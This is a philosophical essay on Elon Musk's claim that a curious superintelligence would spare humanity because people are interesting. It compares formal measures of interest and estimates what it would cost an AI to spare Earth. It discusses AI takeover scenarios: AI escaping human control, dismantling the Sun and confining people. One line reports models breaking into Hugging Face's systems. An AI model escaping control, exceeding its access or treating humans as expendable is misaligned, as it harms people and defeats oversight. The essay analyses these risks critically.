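# Is a World with Humans More Interesting than a Dead World? Interest, Species Diversity and Consciousness as Values

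## Where the question comes from and what it asks

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, launched the artificial intelligence company xAI in July 2023 to build an AI whose purpose was to understand the universe. He gave a reason for thinking that such an AI would let people live even if it were a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task and that nobody has yet built. The AI would be curious, he said, and to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes these words from a public audio talk on Twitter on 14 July.

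The remark belongs to the debate about AI safety, but it raises an older question in moral philosophy about what makes one possible world better than another. Suppose a world with people is more interesting than a world without them. It may be better for that reason, or it may be better because it has a great variety of living species or because somebody in it is conscious, and its being interesting is a side effect.

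### The claim since 2023

The earliest version predates xAI by a few months. In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned an AI called TruthGPT, which would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him as saying that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". Fortune (2023) dates the recording to 13 April, and the segment aired on the 17th.

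Calling humanity "an interesting part" is a weak claim, since the same could be said of Saturn's rings. By July the claim had become a comparison, which is stronger. At a first Twitter talk on 12 July, which Dezeen describes from a Reuters report, Musk called humanity "just much more interesting than not-humanity". Two days later he compared humanity with the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system, and guessed that all of them combined were less interesting. xAI's summary of that talk, copied into the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, gives the example of Mars, which it describes as very interesting but much less so than people.

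Musk's argument has barely changed since. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* reports an undated clip in which he compares people with gas, dust and asteroids and says a maximally curious AI will "probably foster humanity". His latest clear restatement is in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August 2026 and aired on 20 October, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In the Chinese translation in 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, he argues that a curious AI would want to support humanity to see what it turns into, and that a future in which humans live on many planets is far more interesting than a universe without them.

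Musk's view of who will be in charge did change. In 2023 he said that spectators don't get to decide the outcome, and gave that as a reason to build AI himself. In July 2025, as Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for people and wanted to be around to see it even if it wasn't. A year later The Economist asked him whether humans would still be in control in ten years. According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thought it "unlikely" and compared people under superintelligence to chimpanzees, which nobody expects to be in charge. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, he would say only that the risk was "not zero", and added that his philosophy by now was to enjoy the ride. Fortune notes that he gave the interview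 before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so he was not reacting to that news.

In August Musk went further. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report in The Information that Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had just bought, that AI will inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX must therefore build it first. Landymore finds this senseless, since it shouldn't matter who first builds something nobody can control. The argument from interest provides a possible answer. A builder who cannot control an AI may still be able to choose its goals, and if it aims to understand the universe and finds people interesting, they are safe without controls. Safety would then depend far more on the claim that people are interesting than it did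 in 2023, when the claim was one idea for making AI safer.

Musk does not always sound as if he would rely on it so heavily. In the Isaacson interview, shortly after saying that a curious AI would foster humanity, he said that a superintelligence would most likely not care about people at all and would leave them alone, as people leave chimpanzees in the forest. (This is also from the translation, so the exact wording is uncertain.) The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because fostering takes more attention than leaving alone. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* quotes his post, in English, on the prospect of losing control: "I hope the AI is nice to us." Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'* reports that when Isaacson asked what people could do about it, Musk suggested putting fewer dystopian stories about AI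 on the internet.

In the most recent interview, released by Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk gave a different reason for keeping people. As translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, he argued that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, whereas humans cope well with conditions on Earth, so they should stay on as a last safety backstop for the machines. *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), from the Russian daily Ведомости, reports that when asked in the same interview why no aliens have shown up, Musk said humans may be "simply too primitive" to interest more advanced forms of life. He did not apply this thought to superintelligence, though it seems to apply there too.

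### A prediction and an evaluation

Predicting what a mind with this goal would do is easy to confuse with evaluating what makes a world good, which might be interest, species variety, consciousness or something else.

While writing up the 2023 talk, Shin thought of a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which separates prediction from evaluation. In the story, a supercomputer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it tortures without end, for entertainment or revenge. If its motive is entertainment, the prediction that a superintelligence would find humans worth keeping comes true, at least for those five. But hardly anyone would call AM's world good, and many would prefer a world in which AM had killed everyone.

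Musk can fairly reply that five tormented captives are less interesting than billions of people living freely and settling other planets, so a properly curious machine would not behave like AM. This improves the prediction of what the machine would do, but it doesn't settle whether a more interesting world is a better one. Torture would still be wrong even if it were more interesting to watch than freedom, so its wrongness must depend on something other than its entertainment value. Similarly, if a superintelligence cleared people away to make room for something it found more interesting, its choice would be evidence about its goals, but we would not have to conclude that the world had improved.

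Musk takes a side on the evaluation even when he isn't discussing what a machine would think. In the Tablet interview he complained about "extinctionists", people who think an Earth with no humans would be better than one with eight billion. He suggested that they start with themselves and leave everyone else alone, rather than replying that an empty Earth would be dull. Elsewhere in the interview he described himself as being on the human team. That expresses loyalty to humans, which a person can feel while finding galaxies more interesting than people.

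### The terms of the argument

*Maximiser.* A maximiser is an agent that ranks outcomes by a single quantity and picks the action it expects to yield the most of it. If $U(o)$ is the amount of that quantity in outcome $o$, the agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value $E[U(o) \mid a]$. A chess program that maximises its chance of winning will give up its queen whenever that gives it the best chance, because it places no separate value on the queen. This is an idealisation that a real system may fit badly, but it shows what follows from a goal that nothing else constrains.

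An *interest maximiser* is an agent whose only final goal is to bring about or observe what is most interesting by some measure. A *truth maximiser* has as its only final goal to know as many truths, or as many important truths, as it can. Musk combines the two when he asks for an AI that is "maximally curious, maximally truthful", but they can differ because some truths, such as the millionth digit of pi, are dull. In the transcript at Readwise, he describes truth-seeking as a third goal, in which the AI should minimise the error between what it thinks is true and what is true, while admitting that it may never eliminate that error. A mind could keep the error small by having few opinions, which is not what people usually mean by curiosity.

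A thing has *final value* if it is worth having for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is worth having as a means to something else. Aspirin has instrumental value, and freedom from pain plausibly has final value. In Musk's December argument, people are valuable as a backstop for unreliable machines. That value is only instrumental, and people would lose it once the machines became reliable. The argument from interest is not much better for people, because they matter to an interest maximiser only as long as they supply more interest than whatever could replace them.

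A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whether or not it has final value. Somebody could build a machine whose final goal was to fill the solar system with postage stamps, but the machine's having that goal would not make the stamps valuable. Likewise, building a mind that pursues interest would not show whether interest has final value.

*Consciousness and sentience.* A creature is conscious if it has experiences. Someone who smells smoke has an experience, whereas a smoke detector reacts to the same air but, as far as anyone knows, experiences nothing. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a burned hand. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but found none of it pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Intelligence is separate from both, at least in principle, because a system might solve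 problems brilliantly without experiencing anything.

Musk often talks about consciousness, and he tends to treat it as useful for some further purpose. In the Tablet interview he says humanity must expand the scope and scale of consciousness because only then can it ask the right questions about the universe. On this view, consciousness is valuable at least partly as a means to understanding. Someone who gives it final value would want it to exist even if it never understood anything.

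### Five worlds to compare

Arguments about what makes a world good tend to go wrong when people are imagining different empty worlds. Five test cases help distinguish these worlds.

| World | What is in it | Anything alive? | Anyone conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeless world | Rock, gas and dust | No | No |
| Insentient living world | Plants, fungi and microbes | Yes | No |
| Wild world | Many species, including sentient animals, but no humans | Yes | Yes |
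| Human world | Earth with humans and other species | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious machine world | Intelligent machines that build and investigate | Not necessarily | No |

Mars, as far as anyone knows, is a lifeless world. Earth before animals was probably close to the insentient living world, if microbes and other early life have no experiences, and Earth before humans was a wild world. The unconscious machine world is the strangest of the five and has no example, past or present. From a distance it might look like a thriving civilisation, with laboratories, telescopes and new theorems every day, but nothing in it would have any experiences.

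The cases are useful when compared in pairs. Anyone who prefers the insentient living world to the lifeless one must value life, or its variety, for some reason other than what it feels like to be alive, since nobody feels anything in either world. The wild world adds consciousness, including the pleasure and pain of animals. A preference between the wild world and the human world is harder to interpret because people add art and science but also drive other species to extinction, so it could rest on several things at once. The unconscious machine world can keep much of the human world's science and engineering, but without the experience.

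A "dead world" can therefore mean a world without life or a world without consciousness. Of these five worlds, the lifeless one most clearly fits the first meaning. Under the second, the insentient living world is also dead, even if it has forests, and so is the machine world, however busy it looks. The claim that a dead world would be no great loss, or a terrible one, is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which meaning they intend.

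Musk's examples nearly all come from the lifeless world: asteroids, moons, Mars, gas and dust. But his phrase is "not humanity", which covers four of the five. Even if people are more interesting than rocks, that doesn't show they are more interesting than a planet full of other animals, or than machines. His critics often make the comparison with a machine world instead, with good reason. A superintelligence that got rid of humanity would still exist unless it also destroyed itself, so it would be choosing between a world with people and machines and a world with only machines.

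It then matters a great deal whether the machines are conscious. Musk traces his break with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, to a disagreement about this at a birthday party in Napa Valley, before OpenAI was founded. By his account, he said they had to make sure that humans would still exist and that machine consciousness would not be all that was left, and Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring his own kind. Musk thought then that a world of conscious machines was not enough, but he may have softened since. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi took from a February 2026 interview the impression that Musk would be content "so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent". If that is a fair reading, what Musk wants to save has shifted from humanity towards consciousness, and he would no longer consider a universe without people dead if it had conscious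 machines.

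## What makes something interesting

Musk's claim that people are more interesting than asteroids compares two amounts, so anyone who wants to test it needs a way to measure interest. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with Musk, and their measures disagree even about very simple objects. Four strings of 1,000 binary digits are enough to show this:

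- 1,000 zeros;
- 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails;
- the first 1,000 binary digits of pi;
- a passage of ordinary English 125 characters long, in the usual computer code of eight digits per character.

The zeros and the coin tosses are both dull, although the dullness of the coin tosses takes longer to notice. Pi and the English passage could be interesting. A measure that ranks the coin tosses highest doesn't measure interest.

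### Two measures that put noise first

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948, when he founded information theory. It is the average amount of surprise in a source of messages. If a source sends message $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A source that can only send zeros has an entropy of 0. A fair coin has 1 bit per toss, so 1,000 tosses have 1,000 bits, the most that any source of 1,000 binary digits can have. English comes in between because readers can guess much of what comes next. Shannon estimated from experiments that English has very roughly one bit per letter, which would give the passage about 125 bits. The digits of pi can't come out any other way, so strictly speaking their entropy is also 0. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace this to the assumption in Shannon's theory that only random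 things carry information, but someone who has worked out digits of pi by hand may disagree that they carry none.

Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov and others defined it in the 1960s, for a single string $x$, as the length of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and then stops:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. (Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, which matters for a string of 1,000 digits but hardly at all for a very long one.) The zeros need only a short loop. Pi needs a longer program, perhaps a few hundred bits, but the same program with a bigger number in it will print a million digits. The coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses itself, because there are far fewer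 short programs than possible lists. Finzi and colleagues give a bound that puts the chance of 1,000 tosses having a program of 980 bits or fewer below $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The English passage probably falls between pi and the tosses. A program can save space by giving common letters short codes, but predicting English well mostly takes knowledge of English, and a program containing all that knowledge would be far longer than the passage.

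So noise scores highest on both measures. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) says that Kolmogorov complexity does not show whether a string contains "sophisticated structure", and *Organized Complexity* (2016) calls the information in a series of coin tosses "totally useless". Also, no program can compute $K$ for every string, so researchers usually compress a file with software such as gzip and use the compressed size as an estimate. But gzip can't detect the pattern in the digits of pi, so its estimate for pi would be about as high as for the coin tosses.

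### Counting the work instead

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that counts running time instead of length. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time that its shortest program takes to print it. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, describe a version that allows any program within $c$ bits of the shortest, since a program that is only slightly longer may run far faster:

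$$\mathrm{depth}_c(x)=\min\{\mathrm{time}(p) : U(p)=x,\ |p|\le K(x)+c\}.$$

Noise now ranks at the bottom, because the program for the coin tosses is just the list with an instruction to print it, which runs about as quickly as the loop for the zeros. According to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015), the measure is attractive because it gives low values to both random and trivial strings. Pi is the deepest of the four because a computer has to calculate each digit, although mathematicians know fast methods and the margin is not enormous.

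A short passage of English has little depth, although Bennett's idea suggests it should have a lot. He thought an object is deep if the most plausible explanation of it is a long causal story, and the story behind any English sentence includes the evolution of the brain and the history of the language. But the shortest program for the passage will not simulate all that. It will contain a compressed version of the text and a routine for unpacking it, which takes almost no time to run. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) makes the more general objection that some highly organised objects have long descriptions and little depth. Aaronson and colleagues worry instead that short, fast programs can draw very complicated patterns. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. If complicated patterns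 can be produced quickly, running time is a doubtful measure of complexity.

### Interest as learning

Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and depth take no account of who is looking. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, starts with an observer who stores everything she sees and keeps looking for shorter ways to store it. Data interest her for as long as she is getting better at compressing them. If she needs $C_t(D)$ bits to store the data $D$ at time $t$, her interest over the next step is the number of bits she saves:

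$$I_t(D)=C_t(D)-C_{t+1}(D).$$

Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the rate of change of what he calls subjective beauty, $I \sim \partial B/\partial t$, where $B$ increases as the description gets shorter. On this account, a mathematician can find a proof beautiful for life but lose interest in it within a week.

An agent that sits in the dark soon learns to predict everything it sees, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise never learns to predict anything. Schmidhuber rightly considers both bored, because neither can make any progress, even though the noise is full of information in Shannon's sense. An observer masters the zeros almost at once. The coin tosses are like the white noise. If she suspects that the coin is biased, she may make a little progress by finding out that it isn't, but after that the tosses never interest her again.

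Pi is much more fun. To somebody who doesn't recognise the digits, they look like coin tosses, and she has no reason to expect any progress. If she then discovers that they are digits of pi, she can replace nearly 1,000 bits with a short recipe. Schmidhuber would call that a discovery, like Newton's law of gravity, which shortened the description of every falling apple. Afterwards the digits are uninteresting again, because she can't shorten their description any further. Somebody learning English makes steady progress for years. A fluent reader makes progress only when the content of a passage teaches her something, so she makes none with a passage she knows by heart.

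Interest of this kind runs out, so it is natural to ask what could keep supplying it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable for an observer. The observer sees a series of artefacts (papers, aircraft designs or moves in a game, for example). After seeing $t$ of them, she predicts a later one, number $T$, with an error $\ell(t,T)$. The series is novel if

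$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad E[\ell(t,T')]>E[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that something harder to predict is always still to come. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad E[\ell(t',T)]<E[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that seeing more of the series always makes any given later item easier to predict. A television that shows static fails on novelty, because once the observer knows the odds, no later screen is harder to predict than an earlier one. If someone keeps changing the channel to a new, unrelated kind of static, the observer does get surprises, but nothing she has seen helps her with the next one.

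The definition needs a series that goes on, so each string has to stand for the opening of one. Zeros for ever contain no surprises. Coin tosses fail in the same way as the static. Further digits of pi look like more coin tosses to somebody who doesn't recognise them and hold no surprises for somebody who can compute them. A passage of English can do better if it begins a long and well-ordered series. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia in order of difficulty, with each article helping her to understand later ones. It works until her memory is full and she starts forgetting what a derivative is. (Their conditions are very strict, since a single article that made a later one harder to predict would break the rule. They suggest a weaker version that only requires such setbacks to be unlikely.)

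The five measures agree about the zeros and not about much else.

| Measure | Zeros | Coin tosses | Digits of pi | English passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy of the source | 0 | 1,000 bits | 0 | Roughly 125 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Very low | About 1,000 bits | Low | In between |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Highest of the four | Low, if the passage is short |
| Compression progress | Almost none | None, once the odds are known | A great deal at the moment of recognition | Depends on the reader |
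| Novelty and learnability | Not novel | Not novel | Not novel to anyone who can compute them | Possible, in a longer series |

### Coffee and cream

A good measure should be low for perfect order, low for noise and high somewhere in the middle. Aaronson and colleagues looked for that pattern in a physical process. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is easy to describe at first (cream above, coffee below) and at the end (an even mixture). Halfway through, it is full of tendrils that take longer to describe, though entropy rises the whole time. The universe seems to follow the same course. It began as a smooth, hot plasma and now contains galaxies and planets. Physicists expect it to end as a thin, even spread of particles about $10^{100}$ years from now.

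Their model, the "coffee automaton", is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each step swaps a random neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles, so the particles affect one another's movement. In the other, each cream particle moves randomly and independently, and any number of them can share a cell. To estimate the entropy, the researchers compressed the grid with gzip. To estimate the complexity, they first blurred the grid by averaging each cell with its neighbours and sorting the averages into three shades (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream), then compressed the result. Blurring removes the random detail that makes noise hard to compress and leaves the shapes a person would see from a few feet away.

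In both versions, entropy rose, while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the grid's width, whereas peak entropy grew with the number of cells. So on a large grid, the part a person might find interesting is a tiny fraction of the total information.

They also found a flaw in their method. Cells near the border between two shades flickered from one to the other, which made the picture seem more complicated than it was. So they used seven shades and let a cell shift by one shade to match the rest of its row. The curve for interacting particles kept its hump, but the other curve flattened to a lower level. They could show that it should be low, because if the particles don't affect each other, the expected amount of cream depends only on the row and the time, so a short formula describes the whole blurred picture. For the interacting version they have only the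 simulations. Compression gives an upper limit on complexity, and a better description of the tendrils might be much shorter.

The blur is a choice that suits human eyes, and Aaronson and colleagues concede that their measure relies on human intuition. They would have preferred sophistication, Kolmogorov's idea for defining mathematically which part of a string is structure. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member, provided that the description of the set and the string's place in it are together nearly as short as possible. They gave it up because the output of a short program that uses randomness is almost certainly typical of that program's outputs, so a description of the program is enough to describe the set, and the sophistication stays low. The coffee cup therefore always has low sophistication, and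 so do people and rocks if the universe had a simple beginning and runs on short laws.

### Is the weather as sophisticated as a brain?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who designs mathematical software, reaches a similar levelling conclusion by a different argument. His principle of computational equivalence, which he set out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple amounts to a computation "of equivalent sophistication". In his view, there is a maximum level of sophistication, and nearly everything that looks complicated has reached it. He argues from the finding that even very simple systems can be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation if they start in the right state.

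Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. According to World Science U, an online teaching site, his view implies that an automaton called Rule 110, the human brain and the weather are all computationally equivalent. Wolfram finds it "perhaps a little humbling" that people are no more computationally capable than automata with very simple rules. He even finds some merit in the old animist belief that a spirit like our own drives the complicated parts of nature.

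If a brain and a storm are equal, Jupiter may be as interesting as we are, which would undermine Musk's comparison. But this inference is weak.

Universality concerns what a system could do if somebody set it up correctly and gave it unlimited time and memory, but people find a brain interesting mostly for what it actually does. Two identical laptops have the same capacity even if one is computing the shape of a protein and the other is showing a screen saver. Nobody knows how to set up a storm to do algebra, and storms don't do algebra on their own.

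The principle is also a conjecture, and Wolfram grants that some aspect of it could turn out to be invalid. It has no formal statement. The critique *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* does not object to this, because the Church–Turing thesis, a famous claim about what computers can compute, has none either. Because the wording includes "almost all" and "obviously simple", it is hard to say what would refute the principle.

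A rock on a beach is an even worse case, because it looks obviously simple and so the principle doesn't cover it. Its atoms move in very complicated ways, but so do the atoms in a dead brain. A living brain differs from a dead one in its larger patterns, which let a person remember faces and plan meals. Treating the rock as equal to a living brain requires ignoring those patterns.

An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how far apart two "equivalent" systems can be for somebody trying to learn from them. They split the information in data $X$ into two parts for an observer with limited computing time $T$. Among all the programs $P$ that run within that time, they take the one that minimises

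$$|P|+E[\log_2 1/P(X)],$$

that is, the length of the program plus the surprise that remains when the observer uses it to predict the data. The length of the winning program is the "epiplexity", the structure that the observer can learn. The remaining surprise is noise as far as she is concerned.

They then trained language models to predict what three elementary automata would look like after 48 steps from a random start. The models mastered Rule 15 quickly, and there was little to learn. On Rule 30 they made no progress at all, so its output was pure noise to them. On Rule 54 they kept improving slowly and picked up a lot of structure. Neither Rule 30 nor Rule 54 looks obviously simple, so Wolfram's principle puts them on the same level, yet the models learned a great deal from one and nothing from the other. (A different kind of learner might do better on Rule 30.)

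Wolfram's principle helps Musk in one way. Wolfram thinks that weather is hard to forecast largely because fluids carry out sophisticated computations that nobody can shortcut. If people are like that too, even a superintelligence would have to wait and see what they did next. But the same would be true of a hurricane, and unpredictability alone doesn't make something interesting, as the coin tosses show.

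### Interesting to whom?

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse and a student of aerospace engineering would both find the designs novel, but only the student could learn from them. A superintelligent alien would understand them perfectly and might find nothing new. Similarly, an oracle that knew the perfect strategy for the board game Go would learn nothing from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play better than any human.

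More computing power can reduce what there is to learn. As Finzi and colleagues gave their models more computing power on Rule 54, the models at first learned more about the patterns that travel across the grid and collide. Past a certain point, a model that worked through the rule step by step did better, and the measured structure dropped abruptly because the rule is very short. Similarly, a superintelligence that could simulate people atom by atom might have no use for psychology. But Finzi and colleagues think the Rule 54 result is unusual. They expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data, and simulating the world from basic physics is probably out of reach for any physically possible observer.

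Even the order of the data matters. The same chess games contained more learnable structure for the models when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them.

Observers also differ in what they care about predicting. Hughes and colleagues include this in their definition through the error $\ell$, since the observer decides which mispredicted features count as errors. A research student reading a paper ignores the font and studies the method. An observer who cared only about mass and temperature would learn almost nothing from a conversation, because she would notice only two warm bodies close together. So the formula can't explain why a mind would find people interesting, because the choice of $\ell$ already determines much of the answer.

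Interest can depend on the observer without being arbitrary. Similarly, whether a plant is edible depends on who is eating it, but it is a fact that koalas can live on eucalyptus and people can't. Hughes and colleagues point out that once the observer is fixed, experimenters can measure how well she predicts. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. Musk names his observer when he says that humanity is more interesting "to a superintelligence", but whether he is right depends on what the superintelligence already knows and what it wants to predict, and he doesn't specify either.

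### The five worlds

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, applied to the exact position of every atom, are higher for hot, thoroughly mixed matter. If a forest or a city were ground up and spread into a warm, even gas, it would take more bits to specify where every atom is. The lifeless world can therefore score higher on these measures than the other four.

If the picture were blurred first, as in the coffee experiment, a forest would probably rank above a gas. But Saturn's rings and Jupiter's storms are lifeless and far from uniform, and nobody has measured planets this way. It isn't obvious that the human world would rank above the wild world either, since people replace forests with wheat fields and car parks.

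Systems with long histories tend to be deeper. *Organized Complexity* recounts what Bennett called the slow growth law, by which the depth of an evolving system can't increase suddenly. Life on Earth is roughly four billion years old and our species about 300,000, less than a ten-thousandth of that time. Years are not computing steps, but this gives little reason to expect the human world to be much deeper than the wild one. Depth would also outlast us, since libraries would be just as deep the day after everyone died, and machines that took them over would inherit all of it.

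The measures based on learning favour Musk's view the most, because people keep producing new things that make more sense to somebody who knows what came before. Using the same computing budget for each, Finzi and colleagues found the most learnable structure in text from the web, less in chess games and least in small images, where over 99 per cent of the information was random. This suggests that human writing offers an unusual amount to learn, at least for language models, though the study didn't compare people with planets. The unconscious machine world could score just as well on these measures, because it produces new theorems every day.

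None of these measures includes a term for consciousness. Two worlds that leave the same record get the same score, even if one is populated by people with feelings and the other by machines without any. Schmidhuber would reject this contrast, because he is willing to call an agent conscious whenever it actively uses an internal symbol for itself. But a machine could do that without having any experiences, so by "conscious" he means something other than having experiences.

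Philosophers differ on whether to look for the interesting in topics or in experiences. Stephen Grimm, in *What Is Interesting?* (2011), asks what makes some topics or questions interesting to someone who wants to know things. On an approach like that, the history of water on Mars can be interesting even while nobody is thinking about it. Lorraine Besser, in *The Art of the Interesting* (2024), describes a kind of experience that engages the mind and that she thinks makes a life better in a way that pleasure does not. If the interesting is an experience, there is none in a lifeless world, however beautiful its rings, or in the unconscious machine world, because nobody in either is interested in anything.

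## Whether a curious superintelligence would keep humans

Musk gave the fullest version of his argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that a mind can do that only if it exists and is curious. Such a mind, he argued, would therefore want more intelligence in the universe, and more kinds of it. It would also want to find out where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to continue. If it got rid of people, it would gain only a few more robots identical to the ones it already had, and it would lose the information people carry and the chance to see what they might become.

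In four lines, the argument is:

1. The AI wants whatever is most interesting.
2. Humans are more interesting than what would replace them.
3. Keeping humans costs the AI little.
4. So the AI keeps humans.

The claims about what would replace humans and about the resources humans use depend on each other. The AI could replace humans with anything it could make from the matter and energy they use. If humans used half the galaxy, Musk couldn't dismiss the replacement as a few robots.

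The conclusion is also modest, since the AI could keep humans without letting them live freely or well. Patel asked whether the best case for us was something like the protected zones people have made for chimpanzees. Musk hoped for more, and said the closest thing to a good future was probably the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where people live in comfort alongside vastly more intelligent machines. But he said these were "only probabilities" and that an AI might not keep to its mission. When Patel suggested that Musk was in some sense a doomer, whose best hope was that the AI would keep us around because we are interesting, Musk said he was trying to be realistic.

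It isn't clear that anyone could give an AI this goal, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, but many different goals can produce the rewarded behaviour. Suppose an AI in training uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may be curious in the way its developers hoped. Or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and might later destroy the solar system so that it can be certain of every fact about what remains. It may be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because they would complicate matters. Or it may want complexity, and prefer random noise to people. Alexander admits that this last case is exaggerated, but he suspects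 that something people find very boring would score highest on most formal definitions of curiosity.

If he is right, xAI may never build the AI that Musk describes. But suppose it does.

### What humans cost

The obvious thing people need is sunlight. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and to keep Earth alive it would have to leave a gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay of 2024, gives the size of the gap. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share of sunlight that reaches us is

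$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}\approx\frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2}\approx4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would never miss it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like some. In the same way, an AI with no interest in anything on Earth would do slightly better without the gap, and has no reason to accept even a slight loss.

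Yudkowsky's essay answers people who think a superintelligence will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. Musk gives the AI a reason to spare Earth, so the essay doesn't refute him. But it does mean that the interest people provide has to be worth at least what the AI would give up by sparing Earth, which is the $77 in Yudkowsky's analogy.

Keeping people alive can demand far less of an AI than keeping Earth as it is. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep all of us going, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and he expects this delay to be the main drawback for the AI. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject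 as very speculative. His least demanding option is to keep people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers.

| What the AI keeps | Rough cost | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Earth in full sunlight | 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| The whole Earth, spared by industry | Less than a billionth of all the resources the AI will ever reach | Redwood Research |
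| Human bodies, energy only | 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky (wattage) |
| People as uploads | About a trillionth of all the resources the AI will ever reach | Redwood Research |

The ways of keeping humans alive that use fewer resources are mostly the ones people would like less. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and put everyone in a shelter.

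Leaving Earth its sunlight could also require an AI to give up more than Yudkowsky's figure. The forum post *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and that an AI could turn this mass into computers. An AI that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to give up the whole star to keep natural daylight on Earth, so it might keep people under lamps instead.

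### When a small interest is enough

Whether people are worth 4.5 parts in ten billion to the AI depends on how quickly it loses interest in everything else. Musk told Patel that scope matters as well as scale, and that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting. In economic terms, adding more robots brings diminishing returns.

Suppose, for example, that the interest of any one kind of thing grows with the square root of the resources the AI spends on it, so that four times as many robots are only twice as interesting. Call the AI's total resources 1 and the share that people need $f$. Let $w$ be how interesting people are compared with robots when both have the same resources. Keeping people then adds $w\sqrt{f}$ to the total, while the robots lose

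$$1-\sqrt{1-f}\approx\frac{f}{2}.$$

The AI gains by keeping people whenever

$$w>\frac{\sqrt{f}}{2}\approx1.1\times10^{-5}\quad\text{for } f=4.5\times10^{-10}.$$

So people could be 90,000 times less interesting than robots and still be worth the sunlight they use. This is the strongest case for Musk's argument. The square root is only an illustration, but any similar curve gives people a large advantage, because the AI would have no other humans but would already have many robots.

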